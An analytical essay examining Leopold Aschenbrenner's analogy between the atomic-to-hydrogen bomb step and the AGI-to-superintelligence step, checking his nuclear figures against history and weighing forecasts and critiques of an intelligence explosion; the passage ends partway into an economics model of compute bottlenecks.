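# The step from atomic bomb to hydrogen bomb as an analogy for the step from AGI to superintelligence

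## What Aschenbrenner's comparison claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner compares superintelligent AI to the hydrogen bomb in *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays released on 4 June 2024. He had worked on a team at OpenAI that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him that April, and he launched the essays alongside an investment fund for advanced AI, as The New Atlantis reports in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He forecast that AI would match human experts by about 2027 and far surpass them soon afterwards, perhaps within a year. He used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that the stage after human-level AI deserves as much attention as human-level AI itself. The United States built the atomic bomb in 1945, and seven years later it set off a hydrogen device hundreds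 of times more powerful.

### The terms

An atomic bomb, or fission bomb, gets its energy from splitting the heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 was a fission bomb. In a hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei. The United States first tested one at full scale in 1952. A bomb's yield is the energy its explosion releases, measured by the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons).

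Aschenbrenner uses "The Super" to mean hydrogen bombs in general. Historians use "classical Super" for the physicist Edward Teller's original design, in which the heat of a fission bomb was meant to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. That design never worked. The successful Teller–Ulam design of 1951 uses radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate fusion stage.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of the essays, takes it to mean AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner's comparison requires a narrower definition, AI that can do the work of an expert AI researcher or engineer, because his forecast depends on automating that job. Superintelligence is AI vastly more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence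 explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI.

Aschenbrenner measures progress by the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He counts this growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten. If a company uses ten times as many chips and finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, its effective compute grows a hundredfold, or two OOMs. According to the abstract of a talk in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), his trend lines have computing power and algorithms each adding about half an OOM a year.

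### Five claims in one short passage

The passage opens the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, under the heading "The Bomb and The Super". In a few paragraphs, Aschenbrenner makes five separate claims about the bombs, and he says in a single line that the same will be true of AGI and superintelligence. A reader can accept some of the five claims and reject others.

Aschenbrenner writes that the atomic bomb alone is perhaps overrated, and that going on to the hydrogen bomb was arguably just as important. Likewise, he grants that AGI would be highly consequential, but uses his strongest language for what follows it. He put the nuclear half of the comparison more bluntly in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded for the release of the essays. He called Hiroshima "just like firebombing" and said that the decisive change came with hydrogen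 bombs and intercontinental missiles. This is a bigger claim than the one in the essay, and it attributes the change to missiles as well as the hydrogen bomb. The first successful test of an intercontinental missile came in 1957, so on this version the decisive change took about twelve years from Hiroshima.

Aschenbrenner writes that hydrogen bombs multiplied yields a thousandfold. For AI, he expects an intelligence explosion to add at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute, a factor of 100,000. He compares this to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he equates with the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. He never applies the factor of a thousand to the step from AGI to superintelligence. He does use it in a later chapter, *the free world must prevail*, for the new weapons that superintelligence might invent and for the destruction a future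 conflict could bring compared with the Cold War.

Aschenbrenner notes that the hydrogen bomb followed "just" seven years after Hiroshima, and he expects AI to move faster. His main expectation is that getting from fully automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman systems will take a year, possibly a few months and at most a few years. He also sketches a slower path, closer to the nuclear interval, on which AI does not speed up its own research. For that case, he asks what another four or eight years might bring if four are enough to get from GPT-4 to AGI.

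Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that both steps are changes in kind. He calls the atomic bomb "a more efficient bombing campaign" and the hydrogen bomb "a country-annihilating device". Near the end of the chapter he describes AGI in almost the same words, as "a more efficient version of what we already know", and says that much more alien systems would come after it. Millions of AGIs would do the kind of research humans do, but more of it and faster, while superintelligence would do things people could not follow. His small-scale example is AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned from human games and then, by playing against itself, learned to make moves no human would have found.

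Aschenbrenner makes the last claim in a footnote. Referring to the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, he writes that much of what was perverse about the Cold War came from replacing atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without adjusting policy or war plans. He does not spell out the parallel for AI. He comes closest in *IV. The Project*, where he calls current proposals for AI governance, such as licences and safety standards, a category error, and predicts that by the early 2030s superintelligence will probably have made the whole US arsenal obsolete. Together with the footnote, this suggests he worries that governments will treat superintelligence as a better AGI and fit it into their existing rules and forces. That worry could be sound even if he is badly wrong about the timing.

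### Do the figures hold up?

Aschenbrenner's statement that the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima had similar destructive power is mostly accurate, and if anything it overstates the atomic bomb's relative power. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American B-29 bombers dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo and burned out roughly 41 square kilometres. His "hundreds of bombers" is right for that single raid, but his "thousands of tons" is right only if the later raids are included. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons and destroyed about 12 square kilometres. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same physical damage as the Hiroshima bomb.

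The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, Ivy Mike, came in November 1952, seven years and three months after Hiroshima. Its yield was about 10.4 megatons, and 10,400 divided by 15 is just under 700. "A thousand-fold" is a fair rounding, and the Castle Bravo test of 1954, at 15 megatons, reached it exactly. (Ivy Mike was also far too heavy for any aircraft to carry, so "bomb" is a little generous.)

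Aschenbrenner also writes that a single hydrogen bomb had more explosive power than all the bombs of the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted nearly 2.7 million tons of Allied bombs in the European war and about 0.66 million in the Pacific. Soviet and Axis bombs would raise the total, but to nowhere near the hydrogen bomb's yield of 10.4 million tons of TNT. Much of a bomb's weight is also steel, so the tonnage dropped overstates the explosive power.

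Aschenbrenner compares the bombings of Tokyo and Hiroshima by their destruction, but he switches to energy when he compares the Hiroshima bomb with the hydrogen bomb.

### Energy and damage

A blast wave weakens as it spreads, because the same energy has to fill more and more air. The pressure at a distance R depends roughly on the yield Y divided by the volume the blast has filled, and that volume grows as R³. So the distance at which the blast can still flatten a house grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area inside that distance grows with the square of the cube root:

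R ∝ Y^(1/3), and area ∝ R² ∝ Y^(2/3)

With 1,000 times the yield, a bomb's damage radius grows 10 times and its damage area 100 times. For the real ratio of about 700, the area grows nearly 80 times. Hiroshima's damage area of 12 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 2 kilometres, would become some 940 square kilometres, with a radius of about 17 kilometres. In 1949, the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, had in mind a damage area of the same order of magnitude.

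| Measure | Tokyo raid to Hiroshima | Hiroshima to Ivy Mike |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs, or of TNT equivalent | about 9 times | about 700 times |
| Area destroyed | about 0.3 times | about 80 times, by calculation |

The hundredfold rule applies only to blast. Heat weakens more slowly with distance, so in clear air the area that burns can grow almost in proportion to the yield, and fallout can travel much further than blast or heat. Even so, 940 square kilometres is the area of a large city and its suburbs. Annihilating a large country would take many such bombs and the means to deliver them, which may be why Aschenbrenner added missiles when he talked to Patel.

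His claim about importance still holds after the correction, because the move to the hydrogen bomb is far larger than the move from Tokyo to Hiroshima on either measure. The numbers are harder to apply to AI. Effective compute is like yield in that it measures an input. The counterpart of the destroyed area would be the system's real-world power to discover, build or disable things, and nobody has a formula for calculating that power from effective compute.

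Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on nearly this point. He said that measuring the distance to AGI in effective compute was like forecasting the first moon landing from the supply of "effective jet fuel". Rockets need fuel, but its supply is an odd basis for predicting the date. Aschenbrenner replied that AI, unlike rocketry as far as he knew, shows a regular pattern. The scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's error, had held over about 15 OOMs. Patel answered that they had held only for the error in predicting the next piece of text. Aschenbrenner then pointed to benchmark scores, which also rise with scale. That is a reasonable answer about capability in general, but it leaves out the link from capability to power, which benchmarks don't measure.

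The missing formula could make a large difference. If power grew with effective compute as blast area grows with yield, with an exponent of two thirds, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute would give about 2,000 times the power. With an exponent of one third, it would give less than 50 times the power. Both exponents are only illustrations, and there is no reason to think AI follows either. Aschenbrenner's own forecast assumes much more steeply diminishing returns, with a millionfold increase in research effort speeding up progress only about tenfold.

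Even a steep discount would not invalidate the comparison, because a smaller gain can still cross an important threshold. A bomb that flattens everything within 2 kilometres leaves most of a big city standing, while one that reaches 17 kilometres does not. The hydrogen bomb therefore changed what a single explosion could do to a city, even though the area destroyed grew much more slowly than the energy. The comparison depends on whether superintelligence has similar thresholds to cross. Aschenbrenner thinks it does, the most important being the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

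### What the comparison does for the forecast

Aschenbrenner's comparison offers very little evidence for his forecast. He expects superintelligence soon after AGI because he thinks that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He defends that with estimates of chip supply, research effort and diminishing returns, none of which rely on the hydrogen bomb. Removing "The Bomb and The Super" would make the forecast no stronger or weaker. Even a perfect match with the history wouldn't help much. The seven years physicists needed to get from fission to fusion reflect the physics and the politics of the early Cold War, and they would bear on AI only if the same cause were at work in both.

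The two steps have one possible shared cause, which Aschenbrenner does not mention. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb inside it as a trigger, much as his intelligence explosion needs AGI to start it. But the atomic bomb supplied heat and radiation, which people still had to work out how to use, while in his forecast AGI supplies the ideas.

The comparison may help readers question the assumption that AI progress ends at human level, since the atomic bomb also looked like an endpoint. This is a fair use of an analogy, and Aschenbrenner uses others for the same purpose, including physicists' early disbelief in the nuclear chain reaction.

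He also applies the comparison loosely. Outside "The Bomb and The Super", his nuclear parallel is always the atomic bomb, and what it stands for varies. It stands for AGI in "The Bomb and The Super", but for superintelligence in the chapter on the free world, where he says the arrival of superintelligence would create a situation unseen since the start of the atomic era. That second use leaves no room for a hydrogen bomb afterwards. *The Project* models a government AGI effort on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, opens with the physicist James Chadwick recalling how he realised in 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable.

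## How the United States got from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

American physicists began thinking about a hydrogen bomb before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In early 1942, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller talked over lunch about using a fission explosion to ignite fusion. That summer, J. Robert Oppenheimer hosted a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, and their calculations suggested it could work. They expected the atomic bomb to be the easy part. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of scientists' role in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, quotes the physicist Hans Bethe's recollection that the group hoped to put its main effort into fusion.

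Fusion turned out to be a much harder problem. By February 1944, the physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that Oppenheimer directed, feared that deuterium would lose its heat too quickly to ignite. Tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, ignites more easily, but it had to be made in reactors, and making it meant making less plutonium for atomic bombs. Oppenheimer gave the Super a low priority but let Teller spend most of the war's last year on it.

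The early forecasts were confident. In October 1944, Teller predicted that the Super would become feasible "a relatively short time" after the first fission bomb. In May 1945, Oppenheimer told a government committee that the Super would take at least three years, and in October 1945 Teller said five years. Participants at a Los Alamos conference in April 1946 concluded that the classical Super would probably work and that simple changes would fix any faults.

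After Hiroshima, many of the physicists turned against the Super. In September 1945, a panel made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised against developing it, and Compton wrote that they would rather lose a war than win one by using it. Fermi and Compton changed their minds again as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and from 1947 Oppenheimer uneasily went along with a very small research programme. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. So hardly anyone was working on the hydrogen bomb for much of the first four of Aschenbrenner's seven years.

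### The case for a crash programme

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Los Alamos had assumed in its planning that this would not happen until 1952. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, and on 5 October one of its five members, Lewis Strauss, sent the others a memorandum calling for "a quantum jump". He wanted a commitment of talent and money comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. Strauss thought a larger stock of atomic bombs would not be enough, because the Soviets could now build those too.

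Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had also come to support the Super. On 10 October, he and his colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on the light elements, and reasoned that a country unable to match American production of atomic bombs had every incentive to go straight for a bigger weapon. Three days later, Teller wrote to his colleagues at Los Alamos that they must either build the Super as soon as possible or be able to say with reasonable confidence that it was impossible. If the Soviets demonstrated one first, he wrote, "our situation will be hopeless".

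These men were guessing about Soviet plans, though Soviet physicists had already begun work on a hydrogen bomb. Their argument didn't require certainty. Strauss later put it to a fellow commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, as three written questions. Smyth, who opposed the project, answered yes when asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try. When asked whether the United States could then risk not having one, he wrote "I don't know".

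### The GAC report of 30 October 1949

The AEC asked its scientific advisers whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report with proposals to expand work on fission, so it was not calling for disarmament. Its members thought the country produced too little fissile material and asked for urgent studies of how to produce more. They wanted more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also "strongly" favoured the booster, a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel inside to increase its yield, provided that tests planned for 1951 went well.

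They judged that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the Super had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They were cautious about any particular design, because only a full test could show whether it would work, and many tests might be needed.

If the Super did work, the committee saw no inherent limit to its size. Deuterium was cheap, and once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could keep adding more. Aircraft could carry only a limited load, but a ship could carry a bomb of practically any power. The committee was considering a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs, which would damage 20 to 100 times the area, since the damaged area grows more slowly than the yield. Its members could not tell whether a Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs would. One of them, the physicist Lee DuBridge,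 tried to work it out that December. He estimated that a Super would use enough material and reactor time to make eight atomic bombs, but that it would take about thirty atomic bombs to do the same damage to any realistic target. After allowing for further costs, he thought the Super would be two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed.

The committee also knew of no use for the Super outside war and foresaw none, whereas fission promised power stations as well as bombs. The members expected any use of the Super to kill enormous numbers of civilians, because few military targets were anywhere near large enough to need it.

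All eight hoped that the world could avoid developing the weapon, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce it, so they attached two statements. Oppenheimer, DuBridge, James Conant, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed the majority annex, in which they wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They did not think that an American programme would deter a Soviet one, and they thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets ever used a Super. They argued that the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war by holding back.

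Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi signed the minority annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", which is harsher than anything in the majority's statement, but they proposed a less absolute policy. They made the commitment to renounce the weapon depend on the Soviet response, whereas the majority would have renounced it regardless. They wanted the president to declare that it was wrong to begin such a programme and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could do without inspectors because other countries would very probably be able to detect a test.

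Galison and Bernstein find both statements under-argued. If atomic bombs were an adequate reply to a Soviet Super, it is unclear why a Soviet refusal mattered to Fermi and Rabi. The members also did not explain why they now opposed work on the Super after supporting slow work on it since 1947. Oppenheimer had written to Conant, the president of Harvard, on 21 October that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later attributed his change of mind largely to Conant, who opposed the Super from the start of the meeting.

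The majority of the GAC opposed the hydrogen bomb programme itself, though accounts often say that the committee opposed only a crash programme. Those accounts have some basis, because the AEC had asked about an "all-out" effort and all eight members agreed that it would be wrong to commit to one "at the present moment". But the majority's statement also said that a super bomb should never be produced. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes an exchange about that sentence from the 1954 hearing that led the AEC to withdraw Oppenheimer's security clearance. The AEC's counsel, Roger Robb, read him the sentence and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." He added that the committee had told the AEC at the time that its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

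He was just as clear in a closed session on 13 April, recorded in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954). He told the board that the members "did not like the weapon". He said their recommendation was not based on doubts about feasibility, and that neither cost nor competition with fission weapons was the main reason for it.

Like Aschenbrenner, the committee's majority in 1949 considered the hydrogen bomb a change in kind. They put the Super "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb" and gave this as a reason not to build one. McMahon, who wanted the bomb, denied that there was any moral dividing line. He asked President Truman what difference it made whether one Super scorched 1,000 square miles or 143 fission bombs did. Yet McMahon also thought the consequences would be fatal if the Soviets got the Super first, so he too believed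 it would transform the balance of power.

### Truman's decision

The AEC's commissioners split three to two against the Super in November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported it and told Truman that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. Truman appointed three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. Johnson was in favour and Lilienthal against, which left the matter to Acheson. Oppenheimer's argument had baffled Acheson, who asked an associate how setting an example could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm.

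On 31 January 1950, the three recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal did so reluctantly. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting and announced the same day that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's leanings, the pressure from Congress and his trust in Acheson.

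The next day, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and attended the 1946 conference on the Super, had spied for the Soviet Union. Partly for that reason, on 10 March he secretly ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs, although nobody yet knew how to make one.

### The old design fails

For the classical Super to work, a fission bomb had to ignite the fuel, and the fuel then had to keep burning. During 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others at Los Alamos found that ignition would be far harder than Teller had supposed, and estimates of the tritium needed rose steeply. By early summer, the reactors to make it were estimated to cost a quarter of a billion dollars. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that the reaction would die out in the deuterium even if the bomb started it.

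In November, Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, warned Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs. The fission programme, meanwhile, was going well. Smaller weapons were on the way, and there might be twice as many of them. Teller told the GAC that better data might improve the outlook for the Super, but he had no new idea. Around the end of the year, a panel under Oppenheimer judged that a hydrogen bomb was unlikely within five years.

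After a year of presidential backing, physicists had mostly found better reasons to think that the bomb would fail. Teller's supporters blamed a shortage of physicists, and Bethe, Richard Feynman and others had indeed declined to join. But with more people working on the classical Super, they would presumably have found out sooner that it was hopeless.

### What Ulam and Teller each contributed

In early 1951, Ulam suggested to Teller that they use the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density instead of simply heating it. Nuclei in dense fuel collide more often, so fusion can spread before the fuel cools or flies apart. Ulam seems to have first thought of compressing the fuel with the shock wave from the fission explosion, and he also seems to have come up with the idea of keeping the fission and fusion parts of the weapon separate. Teller saw that X-rays from the fission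 bomb could compress the fuel better. The two men set out the approach in a secret report on 9 March 1951, and by 4 April Teller had a design on paper for a new type of hydrogen bomb.

Much of the evidence about who thought of what is still secret, and the participants' accounts conflict. Teller said in a 1999 interview that he had contributed and Ulam had not. Carson Mark, a Los Alamos physicist who disliked Teller, thought that Teller would have got no further without Ulam. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that Teller was the principal inventor, with "many important" contributions from Ulam and others. The weapon needed both compression and the use of radiation, and on the available evidence it is reasonable to credit the first to Ulam and the second to Teller.

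They also argued about whether the idea could have come sooner. Bethe, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, wrote in 1952 that Teller's breakthrough was an unpredictable inspiration that extra staff and money would not have hastened. Teller maintained that it grew naturally out of earlier work, and that with more effort Los Alamos might have found it as early as 1946 or 1947. Galison and Bernstein point out that Teller's critics praised his genius to defend the laboratory against the charge of delay, while Teller played it down to press the charge.

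Oppenheimer's view was closer to Bethe's. He told the hearing that the country might have had the weapon by about 1948 if it had had good ideas in 1945 and the will to use them. Without the ideas of 1951, he did not think it would have had one even in 1954. The larger effort of 1950 did not produce the key idea, which suggests that Bethe was right about the idea itself. But that effort did show that the old design was a dead end, and Teller himself recalled that Ulam came to him because Ulam was dissatisfied with that design.

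The new design won Oppenheimer over. He hosted a meeting at Princeton in June 1951 to review the programme and, by Teller's account, warmly supported the new approach. In 1954 he explained that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. There were also practical reasons to support the design. It removed the enormous demand for tritium, and so much of the conflict with the fission programme. It also made a Soviet hydrogen bomb look more likely, which persuaded Bethe to join the work.

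This is hard to reconcile with Oppenheimer's statement that the GAC had objected to the weapon and not to its feasibility. He partly acknowledged the difficulty, saying that it was "a matter of speculation" whether the committee would have taken the same view in 1949 if it had known what its members knew later. He still disliked the bomb, and said at the same hearing that the United States would be safer if neither side had developed it.

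### George, Mike and King

The United States conducted the Greenhouse George test at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, on 9 May 1951. Los Alamos had planned it before the new idea emerged, and Teller was worried enough to bet Lawrence five dollars that it would fail. A large fission bomb ignited a small amount of deuterium and tritium, producing the first man-made thermonuclear reaction. The result supported the use of radiation to carry energy from the bomb to the fuel, but the test couldn't show that a large mass of fuel would burn.

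The Ivy Mike test of 1 November 1952 showed that Teller and Ulam's design worked, less than twenty months after their report. Mike used liquid deuterium, which needed a refrigeration plant, and the device weighed about 73 tonnes. The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 used a solid fuel and gave the United States a version that an aircraft could carry. The GAC's forecast of October 1949 therefore held up well, even though its members had the wrong design in mind. The full-scale test came after three years and a usable weapon after less than four and a half.

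About two weeks after Mike, an American bomber dropped Ivy King, the most powerful pure fission bomb the United States had built. It yielded about 500 kilotons, roughly 33 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. (Galison and Bernstein say forty times, which fits an older, lower estimate for Hiroshima.) Some of King's designers had seen it as a possible substitute if the hydrogen bomb failed. A fission bomb is difficult to make much larger, because the more fissile material it contains, the harder it is to keep a chain reaction from starting too early.

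Mike was about 21 times as powerful as King. If we count in factors of ten, as Aschenbrenner does for AI, improvements to the fission bomb accounted for slightly more than half of the increase from Hiroshima to Mike, and the new idea accounted for the rest. In November 1952, the United States could have used King in a war, but not Mike. But King was near the practical limit for a fission bomb, while Mike was the first full-scale test of a design that could produce much larger explosions.

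## Whether superintelligence would follow AGI as quickly

Seven years passed between Hiroshima and Ivy Mike, and for about four of them hardly anyone was working on the hydrogen bomb. Aschenbrenner expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take about a year, because he thinks an enormous workforce would start on it at once.

### A hundred million researchers

In *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that workforce from the chips he expects AI companies to have by 2027, the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip of the early 2020s). He assumes that an hour on one chip costs a dollar. At the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of nearly 200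 million people. He sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024.

He then discounts this figure heavily. He expects about a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold, which would raise the yearly gain due to better algorithms from half an order of magnitude to five.

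The forecast depends much less on the size of the workforce than on how much progress the extra researchers would produce, which is what his critics mostly dispute. If a millionfold increase in effort gives a tenfold speed-up, and the relation is a simple power law, the speed-up grows with the sixth root of effort. Progress would then still go between four and five times faster if he has overestimated the workforce a hundredfold.

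### The bottlenecks he concedes

Automated AI researchers would test their ideas by training models, and 100 million of them would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner thinks this shortage of compute for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck, but he argues that researchers can test many ideas on small models. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took a few days to train on eight chips. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Any gain in efficiency would also let the automated researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

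Aschenbrenner credits the best counterargument to his friend James Bradbury. If more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning should contribute more to the leading labs' progress than they do. Bradbury thinks they contribute so little because they don't have enough compute. Aschenbrenner replies that fewer than tens of thousands are strong researchers, that most worked on other things, and that they don't know the labs' methods. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but hadn't pulled far ahead. The first replies make academics a poor test case, but a rumour about one company is weak evidence that compute matters less than Bradbury thinks.

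The last tasks to be automated could also hold everything up. If AI does 70% of a job instantly and people do the other 30% at their old speed, the whole job goes only about 3.3 times faster. Even at 90%, it goes only ten times faster. Aschenbrenner accepts this and gives a slower schedule in case the last tasks prove stubborn:

- In 2026–27, AI can almost replace an engineer but has blind spots elsewhere, and work goes 1.5 to 2 times faster.
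- In 2027–28, AI can automate more than 90% of research, and progress goes at least three times faster.
- In 2028–29, progress goes at least ten times faster and leads to superintelligence.

He also grants that ideas get harder to find. By his rough estimate, algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years, while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. A hundredfold improvement in algorithms would let a lab run a hundred times as many automated researchers. If the next hundredfold improvement needs only ten times as many researchers, progress keeps accelerating.

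A serious weakness of this estimate is that he credits the researchers with all the progress in those four years. By his own trend lines, computing power also grew about a hundredfold over that period, and some of the progress presumably came from the extra experiments this allowed. During an intelligence explosion lasting a year, the number of researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips barely changed.

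Aschenbrenner argues that even if progress eventually slowed, the one-time boost from a millionfold increase in effort could first deliver several orders of magnitude of progress. His forecast therefore doesn't require an explosion that sustains itself indefinitely.

### Two kinds of nuclear jump

At the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner compares doubts about an intelligence explosion with physicists' doubts about the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s. The chain reaction matches his mechanism more closely than the hydrogen bomb does. In a lump of uranium, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split others. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows until the lump blows apart. Similarly, an intelligence explosion would need each round of improvements to speed up the next.

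Katja Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) warned against confusing the chain reaction inside a single device with the jump in explosive power when nuclear weapons arrived. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Older explosives also ran on chain reactions, so Grace attributes the jump to the huge gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions, with no usable reactions in between. She sees no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI. Recursive self-improvement might still be fast, but the history of explosives gives no reason to expect it.

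In a second post, *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace added that weak early bombs were impossible because a bomb needs a critical mass of fuel. A commenter pointed out that the United States built a bomb with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Small nuclear weapons are therefore possible, though this one came well after the large ones.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first atomic bombs increased energy per kilogram by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend. But the study found no clear reduction in cost for the same energy. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. The price data are thin, and they compare bare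 explosive with finished nuclear weapons, which makes TNT look cheaper than it was.

These figures are for the atomic bomb, while Aschenbrenner's comparison is about the step after it. That step had no comparable energy gap behind it, because a kilogram of fusion fuel releases only a few times as much energy as a kilogram of uranium. Dividing each device's yield by its weight gives a rough version of the same measure for the hydrogen bomb:

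| Device | Date | Yield | Weight | Tons of TNT per tonne of device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat Man (fission) | August 1945 | 21 kilotons | 4.7 tonnes | about 4,500 |
| Ivy Mike (fusion) | November 1952 | 10.4 megatons | 73 tonnes | about 140,000 |
| Ivy King (fission) | November 1952 | 500 kilotons | 3.9 tonnes | about 130,000 |
| Castle Bravo (fusion) | March 1954 | 15 megatons | 10.7 tonnes | about 1.4 million |

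For its weight, Mike was hardly more powerful than the best fission bomb of the same month. The large gain in power for weight came sixteen months later, with Castle Bravo. Mike mattered because it removed the practical limit on a bomb's power.

This gives Aschenbrenner a better parallel than a gap in physics would, because he argues that AGI also removes a limit, the supply of researchers. The computing power for their experiments would still be limited, unlike the supply of deuterium.

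### "Turn the crank"

Aschenbrenner writes that after AGI "we'll turn the crank one more time", or two or three, to reach superintelligence. The hydrogen bomb required a new idea, the Teller–Ulam design, rather than another round of the same process.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI is in a similar position. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough. He considers the reply that AI will make these innovations itself and dismisses it as a futurist trope from the 1960s.

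The age of the idea doesn't count against it, and "turn the crank" understates what Aschenbrenner's argument requires. His 5 OOMs would come entirely from better algorithms, so he too expects many new ideas. He and Newport disagree about whether AI could find them. Unlike an atomic bomb, AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense can do an expert researcher's job, which includes having ideas. If Newport is right that AI can't do this, AGI in that sense is further off than Aschenbrenner thinks. But the objection is much weaker evidence about how long the next step would take once such an AI existed.

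Kannegieter argued in 2024 that scale alone would not produce AGI within three years. Some of his evidence, such as GPT-4's trouble with five-digit arithmetic, does not apply to later models, but he was right to ask whether models could produce original research.

Aschenbrenner thinks the ideas may be easy to find, because some of the biggest breakthroughs in machine learning were very simple. One was adding a layer's input back to its output, and another was fixing a bug. But compressing the fusion fuel also sounds simple now, and very good physicists missed it for years. Bethe thought that more staff would not have produced that idea sooner. A hundred million AI researchers would at least have many more chances to find such an idea, though copies of one model may tend to miss the same things.

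### Can researchers replace computing power?

Economists have tried to measure the bottleneck that worries Aschenbrenner most. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an equation for how quickly algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

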